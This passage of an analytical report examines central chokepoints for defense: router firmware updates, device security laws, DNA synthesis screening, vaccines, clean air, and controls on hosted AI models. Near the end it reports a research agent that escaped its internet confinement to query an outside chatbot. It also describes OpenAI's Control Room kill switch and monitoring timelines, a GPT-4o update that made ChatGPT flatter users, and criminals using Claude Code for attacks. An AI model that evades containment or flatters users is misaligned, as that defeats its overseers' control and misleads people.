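Internet providers can do the same for the routers they supply. Many use a remote-management protocol called TR-069 to change settings and install firmware without the customer's help. In November 2016 an attack aimed at this kind of remote management knocked out the routers of about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's roughly 20 million fixed-line customers. The company had new firmware ready within about a day, and customers could get it by unplugging the router and plugging it back in. Few owners could have found and installed a fix themselves that quickly, especially without a working connection.

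The same case shows the danger, because the attackers came in through the port that providers use to manage routers. Many identical routers can also fail at once. In October 2023 an attacker permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers at one American provider within 72 hours, according to the network company Lumen, and the provider had to replace them. Lumen could not establish how the attacker first got in.

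A provider also updates only its own equipment, not a router the customer bought in a shop or the cameras and thermostats connected to it. Patching a router doesn't correct a faulty certificate check inside a camera.

### Legal duties to supply updates

Laws can raise the share of devices for which an update exists. The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied since April 29, 2024 to most consumer devices that connect to the internet. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to publish a way to report flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. It sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one, and buyers who want longer support have to notice this and choose another product.

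The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. From December 11, 2027, makers must deal with flaws in new products for at least five years, or for as long as people can expect to use the product if that is shorter. Automatic security updates must be on by default where they suit the product, and users must be able to opt out. Makers are also responsible for flaws in components, including the libraries they choose. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

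One part of the act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively using in their products, including products already on sale. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being used. This gives officials early notice of attacks, but a maker can comply without having a fix, and the rule doesn't cover a flaw like wolfSSL's unless someone knows of an attack.

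These laws take years to have an effect. The European duty to supply updates doesn't cover products sold before the 2027 date unless the maker later changes them substantially, so it excludes most devices that contained the flawed wolfSSL in April 2026. People may keep a router for a decade. There is no published count of devices patched because of either law, and for the European update duty the number is still zero. The default setting may be the most useful provision for the next flaw of this kind, because it affects both shares in the earlier calculation by requiring the maker to produce the update and letting it install without any action by the owner.

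### Removing malware by court order

When a device's maker no longer supports it and its owner does nothing, a government can step in. Since December 2016, federal court rules have allowed a single American judge to authorize the FBI to access infected computers in many districts at once. The FBI has used such powers several times against networks of hijacked routers and similar devices, which foreign hackers use to hide where their attacks come from.

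| Announced | Hackers, according to the US government | Devices | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Russian military intelligence | WatchGuard and Asus network devices | The devices that controlled a network of thousands |
| January 2024 | Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon | Mostly Cisco and Netgear routers | Hundreds in the United States |
| February 2024 | Russian military intelligence | Ubiquiti routers | Hundreds |
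| September 2024 | Chinese hackers known as Flax Typhoon | Routers, cameras and storage devices | A network of more than 200,000 worldwide |

The commands take effect quickly, but the preparation is slow. Investigators have to identify the malware, work out how to remove it without damaging the device, test the method and persuade a judge to authorize it. The malware in the 2022 case, Cyclops Blink, had been in use since at least June 2019. WatchGuard gave owners tools for removing it on February 23, 2022, but most of the devices were still infected in mid-March, according to the Justice Department. A court authorized the FBI's operation on March 18.

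The operations usually remove the malware without repairing the flaw that let it in. In the Volt Typhoon case, the FBI also changed settings to keep the hackers out, but restarting the router undid the change. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued updates, so owners who wanted lasting protection had to buy new ones.

Court orders are also a poor fit for the wolfSSL flaw. An attacker who forges a certificate can intercept a connection without installing anything on the device, so there may be no malware to remove. The FBI would instead have to rewrite the firmware of uninfected devices across thousands of models, and any mistake could leave them unusable. That would be a much larger intrusion than the one judges have approved so far.

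### Whom to help first

There are too few people to fix every flaw, so somebody has to choose which defenders get help first. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricting the most capable AI models to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. It describes two ways to set priorities. One is to start with the defenders that have the widest reach, such as cloud companies, content delivery networks and firms that manage security for others, because giving them better AI tools protects many organizations at once. The other is to start with energy, water, transport and communications, because failures there do the most harm.

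The argument for reach is strongest where a defender can act on its customers' behalf, as Cloudflare did with the React rule. wolfSSL's library is in billions of devices, but the company can't update any of them, so the number of devices containing its code overstates its reach. Faster work at wolfSSL could have saved at most the 13 days between report and release, while some of the packages that device makers build on still lacked the fix months later. Ee and Kraprayoon include shared software among their priorities, and an unpatched library leaves everyone downstream exposed. For devices, though, helping the makers who control firmware updates would probably protect more people than finding more flaws in the libraries.

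They warn about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which hold sensitive data or run essential systems but have long spent too little on security. To use a new AI tool, these organizations need people who can supervise it and fit it into old systems without interrupting treatment or the water supply, and they compete for those people with banks that pay more. Until now, many were safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market.

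Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for the last stage too. National laboratories would test defensive tools on digital copies of control systems, and engineers would work inside hospitals and utilities to install them. They cite an American program, UPGRADE, that is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Their proposal is a reasonable response to the staff shortage, but it is slow. They expect training skilled security staff to take years, and estimate that models anyone can download trail the most advanced by about eight months.

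## Screening DNA orders, and what is left if screening fails

Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger before making the DNA. Almost anyone who wants to build or alter a virus needs synthetic DNA, and most laboratories buy it from a company that makes it to order. This defense against engineered biology depends on a few hundred companies, whereas defending hospitals and utilities takes work at thousands of sites.

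### How a company checks an order

Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, which carry out most functions in living things. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A researcher who wants to study a protein sends a DNA company the sequence that encodes it, and the company ships a vial of the DNA within days.

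A company that screens orders runs each sequence through software before making the DNA. The software compares the sequence with databases of sequences linked to toxins and pathogens, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order, and staff can ask the customer what it is for. The company also checks whether the customer is a real researcher with a plausible reason to buy.

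The second check costs more because somebody has to look up a customer's publications, employer and presence on sanctions lists, while free software can screen sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI assistance cut that to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy. A typical gene costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add between 7% and 20% to the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

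Companies also have to decide which DNA sequences count as dangerous. Governments list the organisms and toxins they regulate but not the sequences, so companies have screened against different databases. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has now sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its list.

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared DNA orders with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has an interest in this result, but the main reason for it is simple. A DNA order shows exactly what the buyer wants to make, which is almost impossible to tell from an order for pipettes.

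An even smaller group of organizations makes the screening software. If one of them improves its product, every DNA company that uses it can benefit, but those companies also share any weakness in the product.

### The Paraphrase Project

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, found such a blind spot in the fall of 2023. They tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognized it, while keeping its predicted shape. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. The screening systems of two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed them.

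The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered 72 proteins of concern: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 proteins from viruses. The team generated about 76,000 redesigned versions and ran them through four screening tools.

Of the contributors listed on Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page, only Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies sell DNA. Aclid, Battelle, RTX BBN and IBBIS, a nonprofit, make screening software, so most of the repair took place at the software makers rather than the DNA companies. *Science*'s own summary, reproduced on Horvitz's page *The Paraphrase Project*, instead describes the partners as four DNA synthesis companies.

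The researchers made none of the proteins, so they estimated which designs might work by predicting each one's shape. They then scored how realistic each design was and how closely its shape matched the original protein's. Designs that scored well on both measures were the most likely to be harmful, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

The unpatched tools recognized nearly all of the original proteins. Their results varied on the most worrying redesigned versions, and Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that in some cases they flagged "barely anything." After the patches, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous designs, according to GlobalSpec. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* gives the 3% that were missed as a share of all variants, but GlobalSpec's narrower reading fits better with the paper's abstract, which reports the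 improvement for designs "more likely to retain wild type–like function."

The 97% is the share of computer-generated designs that screening blocked, and nobody knows how many of the 3% it missed would be toxic. IFP reports that when researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way and then made them, the new versions didn't reliably work. Redesigned toxins might work more or less reliably than those proteins did.

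| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the gap, and finish an internal report on October 27 |
| One to two weeks after the discovery | The main screening tools have a first fix |
| About July 2024 | The team tells DNA companies worldwide about the gap and the patches |
| December 2024 | The team posts a first version of the paper, with many details left out |
| October 2, 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

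Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two, but Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, an account from the same team, says the work took ten months. The first figure seems to refer to the quick fix for ricin. The team then had to test whether the fix also worked for other toxins and for viral proteins, improve it, and give it to companies that had not been told about the confidential work.

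Publication took more than another year. Some experts wanted the team to publish everything so that others could build defenses, while others wanted it to publish nothing. The journal's reviewers asked for details that the team had withheld. IBBIS agreed to hold the sensitive material in three tiers, and it checks who is asking before releasing any of it. That material includes a list of the designs that the software missed, which would be the most useful part to an attacker.

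### How the repair compares with a software patch

The quick fix for ricin took about as long as wolfSSL's corrected version, which came out 13 days after Anthropic's report. The ten-month repair was far slower than the response to the React flaw. The developers fixed that flaw in two days, and Cloudflare had a filter running in three days.

The delay was less dangerous than it would have been for React, because nobody seems to have been attacking. React's users faced attempted break-ins within hours of the announcement. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins. His estimate can only include attempts that somebody noticed, but that is still far fewer than the millions of attacks a week in React's case. With so few attempts, the team could test its patches properly before sending them out. It could also keep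 the problem secret more easily, because it could start with a few companies and tell the rest once it had something to give them.

In one respect, a slow repair does more lasting harm in biology than in computer security. Once a server's owner patches a flaw and removes anything an intruder left behind, the flaw no longer matters. A patch to DNA screening software only affects later orders, and customers still have any DNA that was shipped before it. Companies that keep records could run the improved software on old orders to look for dangerous sequences they missed.

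Horvitz wanted biosecurity worldwide to be patched the way Windows Update patches computers, in the background and without disturbing anyone's work. The comparison partly holds. If a DNA company uses a screening service that runs on the software maker's computers, the maker can install a patch once and cover every order from then on. Customers don't have to do anything and usually won't know about the change.

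But the world's DNA companies have no shared update system like the one built into Windows. The team sent its patches out through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group whose members have agreed to screen orders. Five companies founded it in 2009, and by October 2025 it had grown to more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries. Even if all of them sold genes, about 160 of the roughly 200 gene companies would be outside the group. Some of those use the same software as members and may have received the patches through it. There seems to be no public count of the companies that installed them.

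Microsoft also releases Windows patches every month, while the Paraphrase Project was a single exercise that began because Horvitz needed an example for a workshop. By the time *Science* published the results, the AI tools in the study were two years old. Diggans wanted somebody to repeat the test every six months. Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS, said that the patched software still looks for a family resemblance to natural proteins, and that "the clock is ticking down" on this method as AI learns to design proteins that resemble nothing in nature. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) also argues that screening tools need constant updates, as software does.

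Alexanian's warning came true fairly quickly. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents had become capable enough to make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. Five months earlier, their organization, Sentinel Bio, had ranked redesign by AI below more urgent problems. The main one was that some companies never screen orders, so a person with bad intentions doesn't need AI to get past them.

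Horvitz's comparison to Windows Update is also weakest here, because a screening patch does nothing for a company that has no screening software, just as Windows Update can't patch a computer that doesn't run Windows.

### Companies that don't screen

Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The share of companies that don't screen is probably much higher, because the large companies that handle most orders are the most likely to screen. That share matters more here, because an attacker chooses where to order, and a company that handles one order in a thousand is as useful to an attacker as a large one.

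Journalists and researchers have repeatedly shown the gap in screening. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London apartment. In 2025, Sentinel Bio's staff received a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome at a shared office without being asked any questions. Such a fragment is generally harmless on its own. A study that same year suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though other experts disputed its methods. IFP reports that unpublished studies reached a similar conclusion, but outsiders can't check them.

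Companies that sell synthetic DNA have little reason to spend money on screening. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if it happened, investigators might never trace the DNA to the company that made it. The company bears the cost of screening while everybody else gets most of the benefit, as with Anderson's insecure machines. A company that screens also has to compete on price with those that don't.

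If an attacker knows which companies don't screen DNA orders, screening is a weakest-link case, and the other companies' screening achieves nothing. IFP argues that this description is wrong because the attacker usually doesn't know. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it.

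Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a model of this. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that a share c of companies screen and that screening catches a share b of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a company at random gets the DNA with probability 1 − cb. After each failed order the attacker stops with probability q, either giving up or getting arrested, and otherwise tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is

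P = (1 − cb) / (1 − cb(1 − q)).

The table uses invented values: a block rate of 0.9, and two values of q.

| Share of companies that screen (c) | Attacker succeeds if q = 0.5 | Attacker succeeds if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 11% |

With q = 0.5, raising coverage from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the attacker's chance by only five percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it by ten. Casagrande's model shows a stronger version of this pattern, with almost no benefit from patchy screening and rapid gains once more than 50–60% of companies screen. This is why Sentinel Bio aims to have over 80% of companies screening by 2030.

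If a refused order has no consequences (q = 0), a persistent attacker will eventually succeed at any coverage below 100%, so P is 1. Companies therefore have to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them, and somebody has to investigate.

The formula also shows that a better patch alone does little. At a coverage of 0.5, raising the block rate from 0.9 to the Paraphrase Project's 0.97 lowers the attacker's chance from 71% to 68%. Keeping the block rate at 0.9 and raising coverage to 0.8 lowers it to 44%.

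The model depends heavily on attackers not knowing which companies screen. The LoJack comparison overstates that ignorance, because a thief could not see the transmitter from the street, but a DNA company's customers may learn from experience how many questions it asks. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. The new American policy includes publishing such a list, because researchers have to know where they are allowed to buy. A company missing from the list may still screen, but the list narrows an attacker's search for one that doesn't.

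### Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. Screening would then have to happen on each machine, which turns a chokepoint into many endpoints. There are still few of these machines, and they can make only short sequences, but both their number and the length of the sequences are growing.

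Manufacturers can restore the chokepoint by building screening into the machines. The U.S. policy of November 2026 requires new machines to refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorized, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that a federal agency must verify.

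The rule does nothing about the machines laboratories already own, an objection Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages makers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. As with old routers, the remaining risk will last as long as the hardware does, so acting while there are few machines will cost much less than acting later. IFP noted in June that nobody was working on the problem full-time, and Monrad and colleagues found the same in November.

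Short pieces of DNA are harder to screen. The American policy covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has criticized this limit. A lower one may be feasible, because SecureDNA, a free screening tool, can check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. But the software has less sequence to match in a short piece, and up to five times as many companies make short DNA as make whole genes. Monrad and colleagues now consider screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself.

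### The duty to screen in late 2026

The American government published its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (HHS, 2009) in November 2009, the same year the five companies founded their consortium. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by the government and private groups.

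The first real pressure to screen came on April 29, 2024, when the White House required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy DNA only from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page. Companies only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some that had made this declaration screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

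The new policy is stricter. A supplier has to screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, and report flagged orders to the authorities. It also has to keep its records for at least eight years, which would let it recheck past orders after the next software patch. An institution can lose its funding if a researcher buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements, and violators can lose access to federal money for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations, says the health department will maintain the public list of approved suppliers.

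The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so its last parts apply from about October 11, 2027. NIST first has to write the standards and test the software. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

It still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has no new reason to start screening. Only Congress can close this gap, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers. The Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, with audits and test attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why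 universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, a general duty to screen would not begin before 2028.

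| Place | Share of gene companies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Binding on buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 |
| European Union | 11% | Mandatory screening proposed in the Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Not given separately | Voluntary guidance since 2024, with mandatory screening a stated government priority |

The European Commission put a screening requirement into a biotechnology bill that ARI (2026) describes as must-pass, though most of the bill loosens regulation. Britain named mandatory screening a priority in 2025. A British cost-benefit analysis estimates that each pound spent on it would prevent £3.50 of pandemic damage, but any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. In June 2026, IFP noted that no government had yet put a general mandate into effect.

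The American rules may also affect screening in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies will adopt screening to keep their American customers, without any treaty. One German company told Sentinel Bio that it had already started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. China has more gene companies than any other country, and the same pressure could work on those that export, but not on those that sell only within China.

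A screening patch took ten months to reach the companies that already screened orders, but the next one could take a few weeks. It took almost 17 years to go from the first federal screening guidance to a screening rule with penalties, and that rule covers only one group of buyers in one country.

### Vaccines after an outbreak begins

Screening can't stop a natural pandemic, or an attacker who already has a live pathogen. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which help no matter how a disease started. Once a disease is spreading, the endpoints are the world's eight billion people.

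COVID-19 is the best guide to how quickly vaccines can reach people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days and gave the first dose to a volunteer on March 16. Britain became the first country to authorize the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 326 days after the genome was published. Most of that time went into trials and manufacturing.

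Delivery then took longer than development in most of the world. The United States, which had bought doses early, had fully vaccinated half its population by August 2021, about eight months after its first injections. By November 2021, about half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but only about one in twenty people in low-income countries had. IFP points out that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, even though this was the fastest vaccine rollout in history.

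A few factories made most of the doses, so production was a chokepoint, and it failed more than once. In early 2021 workers at a plant in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another company's, ruining up to 15 million doses. That spring India stopped most vaccine exports because its own cases were rising. The Serum Institute of India was the main supplier to COVAX, the program that bought vaccines for poorer countries, and its deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November.

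The last step, getting vaccinated, was up to each person. Americans could get a free dose almost anywhere by the summer of 2021, but two years later about 30% had still not completed the first course. Many had decided against it, so slowness doesn't fully explain the gap, just as it doesn't for the last unpatched servers.

The current international target is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 endorsed in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for a first authorization and for large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Meeting it would have saved 226 days in 2020. The 100 days end before factories have made most of the doses, and the target doesn't shorten the months after that. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020.

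Even 100 days is a long time for an epidemic. If 100 people are infected on day 0 and the total number of infections doubles every five days, it will pass 100 million by day 100, after 20 doublings. If precautions slow the doubling time to 20 days, there will be only five doublings and 3,200 infections. No real epidemic would grow so steadily, because people change their behavior, but the example shows how much precautions can matter before a vaccine exists.

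### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes. The American N95 standard requires the filter to stop at least 95% of test particles. Some air leaks in around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted N95 reduces the particles the wearer inhales to a tenth. A respirator works as soon as someone puts it on, even against pathogens that no one has identified yet.

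The supply of masks depends on a few factories and on government stockpiles. At the start of 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. China, which made about half of the world's masks, raised its daily output roughly twelvefold in February 2020, but nearly all of these were simple masks that don't seal against the face. In April American health officials advised the public to wear cloth coverings, partly to save respirators for hospitals. The government didn't start giving the public free N95s until January 2022, when it released 400 million, slightly more than one per person.

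Stockpiling could remove most of that delay. Reusable rubber or silicone respirators last for years if their filters are replaced, so a government could store them near the people who would need them, or hand them out in advance to nurses, power plant operators and delivery drivers. No international target for respirators is as prominent as the 100-day target for vaccines.

No central decision can ensure that a respirator fits or that people wear it at the right moment. Someone who takes it off for lunch in a crowded room loses much of the benefit. But a respirator protects its wearer regardless of what others do, so each additional user gains something even if most people refuse to wear one.

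### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaner air protects people without any effort on their part, once somebody has installed the equipment. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate E in a room of volume V, and the room gets λ changes of clean air an hour, the concentration of virus settles at about

E / (λV).

Raising λ from one to five therefore removes 80% of the virus from the room's air. In the Wells–Riley model, which epidemiologists use for airborne disease, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose). If each other person in the room had a 30% chance of infection at one air change an hour, cutting the dose to a fifth would lower that chance to about 7%. The clean air can come from outdoors or from a filter, and ultraviolet lamps that inactivate the virus have the same effect. None of these helps much against someone coughing at close range.

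In May 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a target of five air changes an hour for occupied rooms. Two months later ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard of 15 liters of clean air a second per person in offices and 20 in classrooms during an outbreak. Both came more than three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and both are voluntary unless a law or building code adopts them.

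Building operators decide how fast this happens. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, far more than the world's 200 gene companies but far fewer than the country's 330 million people. An operator who already has good equipment can turn up the ventilation within minutes. Planning, paying for and installing new equipment may take a year, although portable filters are much quicker. Change can be slow even when federal money is available, as it was for schools. In a CDC survey in early 2022, fewer than 40% of American public schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems, and fewer than 30% used portable high-efficiency filters in classrooms.

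| Defense | What a few organizations control | What building operators control | What each person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Design, approval and manufacturing | Little | Whether to get vaccinated |
| Respirators | Manufacturing and stockpiles | Whether staff and visitors have to wear them | Fit, and wearing them at the right time |
| Indoor air | Standards and the supply of equipment | Installing and running it | Air at home |

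A school district or a supermarket chain can improve the air in hundreds of buildings with one decision, which makes it a small chokepoint. Homes have no such operator, so each household has to buy a filter or open a window itself. When someone in the family is sick, the others may breathe the same air all night.

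## Cutting off misuse of hosted AI models, and models anyone can download

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. The provider is the model's only operator and receives every request before the model answers it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run their own copy, which makes them the operator of that copy.

### What a provider can switch off

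Providers of hosted models can stop misuse by suspending an account, adding a filter, reserving some abilities for selected customers, or withdrawing a model. The filter is often a smaller AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. All four measures are central defenses, since nobody else has to install anything.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation and built a filter to recognize similar activity.

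Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a larger case from the following month. Anthropic detected a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude Code to simultaneously attack about 30 organizations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. AI agents did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. The attackers had already got into a few of their targets.

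Suspending an account takes moments, so most of those ten days probably went into finding the accounts. It also matters how soon the attacker can come back. Suppose that an attacker works for D hours before each suspension and then needs R hours to get another account. The attacker is active for a share of the time equal to

D / (D + R).

| Time until suspension (D) | New account takes 1 hour (R) | New account takes 10 days (R) |
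|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 99.6% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.4% |

These invented values show why a provider needs both good monitoring, which shortens D, and identity checks, which lengthen R. The formula overstates how well bans work against attackers who keep several accounts open or use several providers. In February 2026 researchers found that attackers had used OpenAI's GPT models together with Claude to break into Mexican government systems and water utilities. If either company had banned them, they would still have had the other's model.

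Withdrawing a model is slower than banning an account. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later. It had already reduced the problem by changing the model's standing instructions, which was much quicker. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from legitimate users, so a provider will usually try other measures first.

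### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news account, OpenAI's Control Room stops a job by marking its identification number as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the jobs it controls get no output.

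The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the job. If each step took the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total time.

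An incident on September 20 took longer. A research agent that was supposed to stay off the internet found a gap in its confinement and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so a working one might have prevented much of the delay.

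Control Room covers OpenAI's own research jobs. The models that customers use run on a separate, more centralized system with its own means of shutting them down, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI can cut off a criminal customer. Stopping the model's output doesn't stop a program that the model has already started on another machine, or recover data it has sent out.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it added about 20% to the computing power used by the jobs being monitored. A large provider can pay for monitoring on behalf of all its users, while someone running a downloaded model has to decide whether to pay for any.

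### Copies that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the files of its LLaMA models with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then many people had their own. Meta and other companies have since deliberately published the files of many models.

A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before release. If it finds a dangerous ability later, it can publish a safer version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded, and the users who cause the most concern have a reason to keep them. The developer also has no accounts to suspend, and the filters around a hosted model run on the provider's computers, so they aren't part of the download.

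Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. A company can use one to search its own code for flaws without sending that code to anyone, and no provider can take the model away during an emergency.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations early access to Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing, even though it hosted the model and could still have withdrawn it. By late May the group had about 50 members, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports the development of Linux and other open-source software. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

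The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to build better safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, could yet reliably keep people from doing serious damage with a model like Mythos. The danger came from attacks on known flaws as well as new ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already published flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many companies wait days or weeks before installing a Windows patch.

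About 150 organizations had received the preview by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for anyone to use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users only. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two models as identical apart from the limits on Fable.

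Those limits cover cybersecurity and biology. When a user asks Fable 5 about a blocked topic, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*. Before the launch, Anthropic had hackers try to get past the safeguards, and none succeeded. That is encouraging, but now that the model is public, many more people can try, with much more time.

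A model as strong as Mythos Preview has therefore been public since June, with its most dangerous abilities behind a filter. Anthropic has gradually extended access to the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on November 30 that verified government security teams could use its successor, Mythos 5.2, through a section of Amazon's cloud for U.S. government work.

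### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

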